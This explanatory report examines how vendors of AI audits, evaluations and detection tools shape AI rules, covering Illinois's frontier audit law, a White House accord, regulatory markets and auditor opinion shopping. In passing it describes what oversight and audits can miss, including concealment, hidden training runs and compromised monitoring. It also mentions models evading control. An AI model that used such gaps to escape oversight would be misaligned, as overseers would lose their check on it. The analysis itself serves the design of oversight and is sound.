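# How companies that sell AI audits, evaluations and detection tools influence AI rules

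## Who sells AI assurance and detection, and which rules create their customers

AI assurance is the business of checking an AI system, or the company that develops it, against stated criteria and reporting the result. It includes audits, certification, evaluations and red-teaming. A related business sells detection tools, which are software for recognising things such as AI-generated media, child abuse images, weapons or a user's age. Much of the demand for both comes from governments. When a legislature requires companies to buy a yearly audit, the firms hoping to sell it have a financial interest in who counts as an auditor, what the auditor examines and how often.

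Those firms take part in writing the rules by testifying, commenting on drafts, sitting on standards committees and publishing opinion columns. Their influence is hard to judge because many of them know more than legislators about how to check an AI system, and advice that makes a rule workable may also increase their profits.

### What the buyer receives

| Product | What the buyer receives | Who usually pays | What the result can show |
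| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit | A signed report that compares a system or a company's conduct with stated criteria | The company under audit | Whether the company met those criteria in the period examined |
| Certification | A certificate, often for a fixed term | The company seeking it | That the company or product met a published standard when the certifier looked |
| Evaluation | Test results on a model's abilities or behaviour | The developer, a government or the evaluator's own donors | What the model did under the conditions of the test |
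| Red-teaming | A list of attacks that worked | The developer, or a company deploying the system | That particular weaknesses exist |
| Detection tool | Software that flags or scores items | A platform, school, employer or public agency | How closely an item resembles the target, with some misses and some false alarms |

A third-party assessor is any person or organization outside the developer that does the checking, whoever pays. In a client-paid audit, which is the normal commercial form, the audited party chooses and pays the auditor.

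A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a rule or its own policy says, so a company with a weak policy can pass one while its system remains dangerous. Evaluations address people's concerns more directly because the assessor tests the model itself, but the method is less settled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Evaluators can show that a model is able to help with a weapon by getting it to do so, but if they fail, the model may be safe or their prompts may have been poor. Red-teaming, in which hired attackers try to make a system misbehave, has the same limit.

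An assessor certifies a product, a process or a person, while accreditation is a recognised body's formal finding that the assessor is competent and impartial. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but that their quality was hard to judge and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

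When real targets are rare, most of a detection tool's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is low. If a tool catches 95% of its targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and one item in a thousand is a target, then among 100,000 items it will flag 95 of the 100 targets and 999 other items. About nine in ten of its flags are false positives, yet the vendor can truthfully advertise 95% detection and 1% error. A rule that mentions only the detection rate therefore gives buyers little information.

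### The sellers and the size of their market

Large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG have long checked organisations against written controls. Cybersecurity certifiers such as the American firm Schellman do similar work on data protection and have extended it to AI. Specialist AI auditors and certifiers, such as AIQA Global, have set up in the last few years, and security start-ups sell red-teaming. Detection vendors are a separate group. Yoti estimates ages from faces, and Evolv scans people for weapons at entrances. Non-profits also evaluate AI, and some of them, such as METR, refuse payment from developers for their evaluations.

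*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that no existing profession is an obvious fit for auditing the largest developers. It says accounting firms know how audits are done but would have to acquire expertise in frontier models. Evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models and do not attest to compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The column also says standards bodies supply methods and never act as the auditor. That is too simple, because BSI, Britain's standards body, sells an algorithm auditing and dataset testing service, which the UK government describes as independent verification that an AI system performs as intended. Malackowski and Malackowski founded AIQA Global, so the lack of a suitable auditor they describe is also a business opportunity for their company.

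The groups are also combining their services. The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the certification company AIUC have announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's certificate for AI agents and quarterly retesting. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as data security.

The best available figure for the market's size covers only the UK. In its AI assurance roadmap, the UK government put the country's market in 2024 at £1.01 billion of gross value added, with more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus what they buy to produce it, so it is smaller than sales. The market is much wider than independent auditing, and the roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small portion of it. The roadmap also cites an estimate of 161 UK-based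 assurance firms. The two counts presumably differ because they define sellers differently.

The roadmap also includes a forecast of more than £18.8 billion by 2035, which implies growth of roughly 30% a year for eleven years. The forecast holds only "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", and it comes from a department that wants the sector to grow and is putting £11 million into an innovation fund for it. Forecasts from vendors deserve even less trust, because vendors use them to sell their products.

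### Four ways a rule creates a customer

A legal mandate is the most direct way for rules to create customers. The legislature requires a class of companies to obtain a check and makes refusal an offence or a civil violation. New York City did this for automated hiring tools, and Illinois has now done it for frontier AI.

A rule can also reward companies for being assessed without requiring it. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions, and a weaker version lets the company offer a certificate in court as evidence that it took reasonable care. Ohio has had a similar law for cybersecurity since 2018, which gives a company a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Such a law doesn't require anyone to hire an assessor, but a company that expects to be sued will often want one,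 and a certificate is worth more when the protection is more generous.

When a government department or large company makes an outside assessment a condition of procurement, every supplier that wants the contract has to get one. Assessment can be slow and expensive. The UK government gives the example of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms didn't take part because of the expense. Such conditions favour assessors and suppliers with enough money to wait for approval.

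Technical standards are the slowest and least visible route. A committee publishes a method, such as the international standard on measuring bias in AI systems that BSI uses in its testing service. Nobody is bound by the standard until a law, a contract or an insurer refers to it. Firms that can assess against it then have a service to sell. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary, but Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that state legislators are using it as the baseline for binding rules. The coalition is an advocacy group that worked on several of those bills.

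A rule can create demand among companies it doesn't name. Eight days after the Illinois bill cleared the House, the software vendor Airia published *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026), which acknowledged that the bill directly covers only a few large developers, then addressed organisations that only deploy AI and might conclude that it "doesn't apply" to them. Five days after the governor signed the bill, another vendor, Captain Compliance, published *Illinois' Landmark AI Regulation* (2026), which offered expert help with third-party AI auditing. The articles show how quickly vendors use a narrow mandate to sell to a wider market, but they aren't evidence that either vendor shaped the law.

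### Illinois: an annual audit by law

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The Act limits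 catastrophic risk to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor's report must contain:

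- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, meaning its own procedures for meeting its obligations, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
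- the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

This audit checks compliance only with the section of the Act on frameworks and their accompanying disclosures. The enrolled text limits the audit to "this Section", which leaves out the separate duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also describes this narrower scope, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of the Act's obligations in general.

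The auditor also does not have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement "relatively modest" for that reason. It also notes that developers' frameworks include lines such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find a company to have broken. A developer that words its commitments this way is less likely to be found in breach than one that makes firm promises.

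Here too, the developer pays the auditor, but it may not make payment depend on the result, and neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

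The Act does not define "financial interest". Malackowski and Malackowski treat evaluators' research relationships with developers as the kind of interest the law forbids, which goes further than the wording. It is unclear whether a firm that also sells consulting to the developer has such an interest. There is no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors, and only the developer faces penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

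Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds that include trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The attorney general, who would have to sue over a violation, may therefore have only the redacted copy to work from.

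The Act also benefits evaluators. A developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the developer must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when it releases a new model. A company could report that it used none, but it would have to say so publicly.

Other governments are considering a different design, in which the state decides who may assess AI systems by designating or licensing private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). California's SB 813 and AB 1405 move toward standards and a register for IVOs, and Virginia has ordered a study of licensing them. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have large developers hire federally licensed IVOs.

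### The White House accord: an auditor by promise

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch, one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing".

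*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's main terms. Each company would put in place "robust internal controls" and engage an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. It would also set up a board committee to consider reports from internal and external auditors, and have an internal team deal with any risks that team finds. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, although its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

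The accord does not say who may be an auditor. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, criticised this in a column for Fortune (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She pointed out that the text sets no qualifications for assessors, no test of independence and no procedure for conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with checks of very different rigour. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could later assess them. Desai asked for minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate".

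Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the column disclosed, and would benefit from such rules. Still, the gap is real, because nothing in the quoted terms would stop a company from hiring a friendly consultant.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The agreed dates do not include a deadline for auditors to complete any work.

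The companies are to hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the control standards, which the companies write themselves. An auditor hired that early may end up advising on the criteria it will later apply, which is the overlap Desai warned about. The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September the auditor was to assess whether controls work. Under the December statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire one "to monitor model safety". An accounting firm could plausibly bid for the September job, but monitoring models is closer to what evaluators do.

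### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture happens when a rule or regulator is steered away from the public interest and toward an industry's interest. In the best-known version of the idea, which the economist George Stigler published in 1971, the regulated industry does the steering. Sellers of AI assurance are suppliers to the regulated companies, and their interests can conflict with their customers'. A developer may want a cheap, narrow check, while an auditor may want a frequent, thorough one that few rivals are allowed to perform. They can also agree, for example on an inexpensive annual check that developers seldom fail. Capture doesn't require bad faith, but it does require a loss to the public. A seller can ask for a rule, get it and profit without capture if the rule also serves everyone else.

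Four questions help to tell these situations apart. The first is what the seller asked for. Testimony, comment letters and lobbying records are better evidence of this than guesses from motive. The second is whether the request was adopted, which successive drafts of the text can settle. The third is whether it would have been adopted anyway. This is usually the hardest to answer, because officials, campaigners and rival companies often want the same clause for their own reasons. The fourth is whether the public gained or lost, given both the cost of the checks and the quality of their findings.

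When an Illinois Senate committee considered a bill regulating powerful AI models, Senator John Curran, a Republican, objected that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments then clarified who could audit, and that the package drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The Senate adopted four floor amendments on 21 May, and Curran later signed on as a chief co-sponsor. No audit firm is among those named as making requests, and Curran's objection suggests that the bill would have gained similar language whoever drafted it. Anthropic has the clearest commercial stake of those named, as a developer that will have to buy the audits.

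Desai's requests are easier to trace because she published them under her own name. They have produced nothing so far, as the December timetable included deadlines but no qualifications for auditors. Any public benefit from the Illinois version will depend on reports that nobody has to commission before 2028.

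## The case that AI oversight needs a private assurance market

Supporters of a private assurance market think governments can't test frontier AI well enough on their own and developers shouldn't be trusted to test their own systems. They want independent organisations to do most of the checking, while governments set the goals and supervise the checkers. Gillian Hadfield, a law and governance scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has worked out the most detailed version of the idea. Evaluators and policy researchers have developed it since, and the British government has chosen to help such a market grow.

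### Why public agencies would struggle

A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it with publicly available science. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that frontier AI is different, because trade secret law and staff confidentiality agreements hide how developers build their most advanced models. University researchers can't rebuild the largest models to experiment on them. Governments and the public therefore know mostly what the companies have chosen to tell them.

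Publishing everything would not solve this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, say many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, and outsiders would need experts to interpret them anyway. They model AI auditors on financial auditors, who read private accounts and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

Governments could employ such experts themselves, but Brundage and colleagues argue that most have trouble hiring and keeping enough of them, and that governments adapt more slowly than companies change their models. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that public employment would not give the best engineers the incentives or support to invent new testing technology, even if agencies could compete to hire them. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in the market they propose.

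In a Washington Examiner opinion column, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield also argues against simply funding CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to run the tests "because the tests don't exist yet." Red-teamers can't yet say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. She wants a licensed market to draw money and talent into solving this measurement problem, work that now depends heavily on a few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

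Governments can evidently test AI models and write exact requirements, so the more defensible argument for a private market is that they can't do enough of either, or do it fast enough. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Hadfield and Clark describe how China's standards authority turned general rules on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. They add that nobody yet knows how these limits affect the systems' quality and cost.

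### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield introduced regulatory markets in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, and she and Clark first applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They were responding to two weaknesses in existing regulation. Legislators can demand that AI be fair or robust, but they struggle to turn those goals into technical requirements. When they leave the job to private standards bodies, engineers employed by the affected companies end up making political choices.

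Hadfield and Clark give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Under it, a company must adopt objectives such as fairness, but decides for itself what they mean in practice. The public also can't easily inspect such standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of ISO's AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

Their alternative has five steps:

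1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. The government licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, once each has shown that its methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires developers to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator. Each developer chooses its regulator and may switch.
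4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its customers and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the results. It can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers do badly.

The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but they are not supposed to compete on how far they achieve the public's goals, because their licences require the same outcomes from all of them. The Illinois audit has no such licences or required outcomes.

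Hadfield and Clark use red-teaming for biological weapons as an example. A government would announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one. An expert group would then judge whether each applicant's testing "warrants high confidence" that a model can't be manipulated into helping non-state attackers produce dangerous toxins. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and add more specific requirements as it learned from the companies' work.

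Investors would know that customers were coming, so assessors could raise money and hire before the duty took effect. Hadfield and Clark expect today's non-profit evaluators to either attract much larger donations or become start-ups.

The same private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. In another of their examples, seven regulators check facial recognition systems, some by auditing the training data, some by testing the outputs, and one by putting cases before a jury. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A developer could then enter Canada and Japan by satisfying one regulator licensed in both, without the two governments agreeing on a common rule.

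### How Fathom turned the idea into IVOs

Fathom, a San Francisco non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organizations, announced its launch with $25 million (Fathom, 2024). It says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers, but its funding statement does not name the donors. Its co-founder and president, Bri Treece, was previously chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety, according to CSIS's *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*. Hadfield is Fathom's senior adviser.

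Fathom works directly with evaluation providers and possible customers to build the assurance market. But it doesn't present itself as a seller of audits, and its funding gives it no obvious commercial stake in them.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has worked in the White House science office, developed his own version of Hadfield's theory. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says that Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies write the technical standards and carry out the audits and monitoring. He expects AI agents to let small teams do far more work, which would change how a regulator should be organised. He would use competition between private bodies to find out what works.

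Hadfield and Clark's private regulators make detailed rules and impose penalties, whereas an IVO verifies that a product meets outcomes the government has set. Fathom also relies more on rewards. It proposes that the maker of a product that passes should receive either evidence it can use in a lawsuit or a rebuttable presumption of compliance, which means a court assumes the maker complied unless someone proves otherwise.

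In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom limits this voluntary approach to ordinary harms to people and property. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. An IVO would have to examine the models with its own tools, whereas an Illinois auditor only has to check compliance. Fathom concedes, however, that a competitive market "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". The case for competition is therefore weakest for the most powerful models, which the compulsory checks are meant to cover.

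Governments have begun to adopt the model. California has enacted a version of it in SB 813, and Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the Great American AI Act draft's requirement for licensed IVOs.

Customers have been slower to appear. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom's account of a workshop it held in Paris in February 2026, reports that panellists found industry demand for independent assurance too weak and venture capitalists hesitant to invest. This counts against the hope that a market will build much capacity before governments act. It fits better with Hadfield and Clark's version, in which investment follows from setting a date after which developers must buy assurance.

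### What a frontier AI audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed description of the product such a market might sell. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

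It also covers the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the overall danger. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal version has broader permissions and fewer safeguards. A company may also change a filter or add a new tool the week after the test. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors and propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that rule out progressively more of them.

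| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
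| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records and interviews across departments | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
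| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. AAL-4 is for situations where the parties expect cheating, such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement.

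Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, and cited METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic as one of the first examples. Of the two levels that could catch a developer hiding something, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

They want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, supervise or accredit them, and punish negligent work, while private organisations carry out the audits. They also see a political advantage in this arrangement, because a government that already controls regulation and national security policy would not also control all the auditing.

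The paper has 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. At least nine work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions or AIUC, all of which evaluate, certify or insure AI or other products. The authors also include Treece, Ball and academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Individual authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse every claim.

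Potential suppliers therefore helped define the service and recommend that governments encourage its purchase. They also asked for rules that would restrict suppliers, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors. These requests are some evidence against simple self-interest, but they aren't conclusive, because strict requirements can also keep out new competitors.

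### Britain's decision to grow the sector first

The UK government treats AI assurance as an industry to develop as well as a safeguard, and its 2025 roadmap identifies four barriers to developing it. First, buyers can't easily judge the quality of services. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Second, assurance companies have trouble finding staff who understand AI, law and governance together. Third, their clients often withhold information, either to protect trade secrets or because they don't recognise the risks. Finally, assurance companies have few places to collaborate on new methods and little commercial reason to invest in them.

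The government decided to start with the people who do assurance work, and planned a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that already oversee standards and accreditation. In its first year, the consortium was to write a voluntary code of ethics, help develop a skills framework and identify the information that different assessors need. A certificate or register for individuals could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors. The innovation fund would pay for new methods of checking highly capable systems.

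Officials considered accrediting assurance firms directly but thought the market too immature. The firms' services vary so much that one set of requirements would be hard to write, and few standards exist to accredit them against. Officials also considered certifying the assessors' methods, but worried that this would suggest experts agreed on methods when they did not, make those methods harder to update, and cost more than small firms could afford. UKAS was already running a pilot to accredit organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so the government was postponing wider accreditation but had not ruled it out.

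This order of work leaves room for new firms and better methods, but buyers have little more than a voluntary code to rely on in a market whose quality the government calls unclear. Sellers also contributed to the government's diagnosis through its discussions with industry and assurance providers. The government attributes the complaints about scarce staff and withheld information to the providers.

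### Why sellers would help write the rules

Supporters want assessors involved in rule-making because assessors know what a test can establish. Hadfield and Clark argue that engineers who have built self-driving cars may be the best people to invent ways of checking them, and that a market gives those engineers a reason to leave developers and work for regulators.

Panellists at Fathom's Paris workshop pointed out, for example, that a typical evaluation tries a handful of prompts, but some failures emerge only in conversations that run to hundreds of turns. A legislator who didn't know this could require "an evaluation" and get one that misses those failures. Fathom has also worked with the evaluator Transluce on the design of IVOs. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a day-long exercise with Transluce's technical team, in which participants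 acted out the verification process and discussed AI that writes insecure code or encourages self-harm.

Hadfield and Clark argue that sellers may devise the methods, but elected governments must decide what counts as an acceptable result. For this reason, they criticise an ISO report on bias that offers statistical measures for discrimination, a question that regulators, judges and juries normally settle. Fathom makes a similar distinction between current proposals. Anthropic and the federal draft would have CAISI set the safety outcomes, while OpenAI would have it set only the audit method. Fathom considers OpenAI's approach weaker.

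In the biological weapons example, it is harder to separate advice on testing from decisions about acceptable risk. How much confidence a government can demand depends on how good the available tests are, so a red-teaming company that advises on the tests also affects how much risk the government accepts.

### Whether governments could control the private regulators

A government that lacks the expertise to regulate OpenAI may also be unable to tell whether a private regulator is doing its job. The private regulator would have better-paid specialists than the government and a commercial reason to please its customers.

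In Hear This Idea's *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, Hadfield answers that companies will cheat under any system. She says that designing the regulation of regulators is "exactly the same problem we currently have now", and that governments are bringing "a water pistol to a gunfight". She claims only that governments would be better equipped than they are today, not that private regulators would be easy to control.

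Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators could improve oversight, partly because a government might supervise five or ten of them instead of 1,000 AI companies. It could compare their results, and each regulator would have an incentive to expose a rival that was cheating. They accept that the government would still need technical staff, steady funding and a credible threat to revoke licences. They cite two examples of weak oversight: the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of underfunded supervision by the US aviation regulator.

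This reply is persuasive for self-driving cars or hiring software, where there are many companies and officials can count crashes or compare hiring rates. It is weaker for frontier AI. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so a government with five licensed regulators would have almost as many organisations to supervise as before. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market. Officials would also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only a couple of regulators. And no government can wait for AI-assisted biological attacks to happen before judging the regulators, so it would have to assess their methods, which takes the expertise it was short of.

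A separate proposal by Hadfield would help with part of this problem. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose the models' size, training data, test results and known risks. Officials could then compare what the private regulators told them with their own information, and would build up technical knowledge by using it.

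## The case that sellers bend oversight toward what they can sell

In the market that Hadfield and Clark propose, governments fix the outcomes first and sellers then compete to deliver them. Critics of private assurance expect sellers to influence the goals as well, by pressing for checks they can perform at a profit. Their argument runs in five steps:

1. A rule that requires a check is worth a lot to each firm selling it and costs each member of the public very little, so the sellers lobby and the public doesn't.
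2. People who rely on an audit can't tell a careful one from a careless one.
3. The audited company chooses its auditor, so it can choose a lenient one.
4. Sellers favour criteria that are cheap to test and easy to reuse with the next client.
5. Companies shift effort toward whatever the auditor tests and away from other safety work.

Part of this case follows logically from its assumptions. If auditors differ in their verdicts and clients can choose among them, more of the flawed systems will pass. If a company's safety budget is fixed, spending more on the work that audits test leaves less for other safety work. But only evidence can show whether legislators adopt the rules sellers want, whether sellers prefer criteria that are cheap to test, and whether safety budgets are fixed.

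### Why sellers would lobby harder than the public

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Citizens who would each lose a little from a policy have no reason to spend time finding out about it. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups of producers organise more easily than scattered consumers.

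If six AI developers each paid $1 million a year for an audit, a handful of audit firms would share $6 million, while the cost spread over the whole American population would be about two cents a person. The public could lose more than the fees if the auditors miss a danger. Everyone would then bear some of the risk, and nobody would notice until something went wrong.

Stigler also argued that industries often seek restrictions on competitors instead of cash because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while freight grew greatly, even though more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

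A compulsory audit is rather like a subsidy that developers pay to assurance firms. By Stigler's reasoning, those firms should want laws that require audits and limit who may sell them. Desai's request for minimum qualifications fits that prediction, but it also fits an honest wish to keep unqualified people out, which was Senator Curran's concern in Illinois. The request alone can't establish Desai's motive.

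Stigler's theory also partly undercuts the critics' case. He thought a small occupation serving a single industry with few employers would struggle to win licensing, because those employers could organise against it. The only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers was veterinarians, who served livestock farmers. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed them later. Auditors of frontier AI are in a similar position, because their few possible clients are all rich and politically active. If Stigler was right, developers should shape frontier audit laws more than auditors do, and firms that sell checks to thousands of scattered employers or websites should find lobbying easier.

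Stigler's evidence was thin, however. He compared when American states first licensed eleven occupations with each occupation's size and concentration in cities. All nine statistically significant results pointed the way he expected, but more than half were not significant, and he called the results "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket says that he "overclaims". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous.

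Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a more moderate version from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argues that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can afford this more easily than small innovators. Strict accreditation for AI auditors could likewise improve audits while shutting out small evaluators who are good at finding problems.

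### What happens when the client can choose the report

Customers and legislators usually don't know how careful an auditor was, even if the developer that bought the audit does, so a careful firm can't charge more for better work. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter limits on technology companies, a "burgeoning audit economy" grew up before anyone had agreed on methods or on what counts as harm. Outsiders could judge quality better if two auditors examined the same evidence and published how often they agreed. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding such measurements.

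Without safeguards, a developer can look for a lenient assessor with little risk to its reputation. Financial auditors call this opinion shopping, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that AI auditing lacks robust safeguards against it. The effect can be large even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors each independently have a 30% chance of passing a flawed system because their methods are imperfect. The chance that all three catch the flaw is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so a client who can commission all three and show only the best report has about a 66% chance of getting a pass.

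If the client had to publish all three reports, the flawed system would pass all three audits only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so three auditors would offer much better protection than one. They offer much worse protection than one if the client can hide the failures.

The reader of a certificate can work out how much shopping for auditors has reduced its value. If half of all systems are flawed and sound systems always pass, about 23% of the systems that pass are flawed when there is only one auditor. When clients can shop among three, the figure is about 40%. The certificate is still somewhat informative, since a system with no certificate history would have a 50% chance of being flawed, but anyone who treats it as a pass from a sole auditor will be far too confident.

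Real auditors' errors are unlikely to be independent. Three firms that run the same test will tend to miss the same flaw, and if their errors matched exactly, the client would gain nothing by shopping among them. But a client may not need three audits, because it can learn which firms are lenient from their past reports or from a conversation before signing, and hire one of those. A law that makes the developer publish every report it receives, as Illinois's appears to, does not prevent this.

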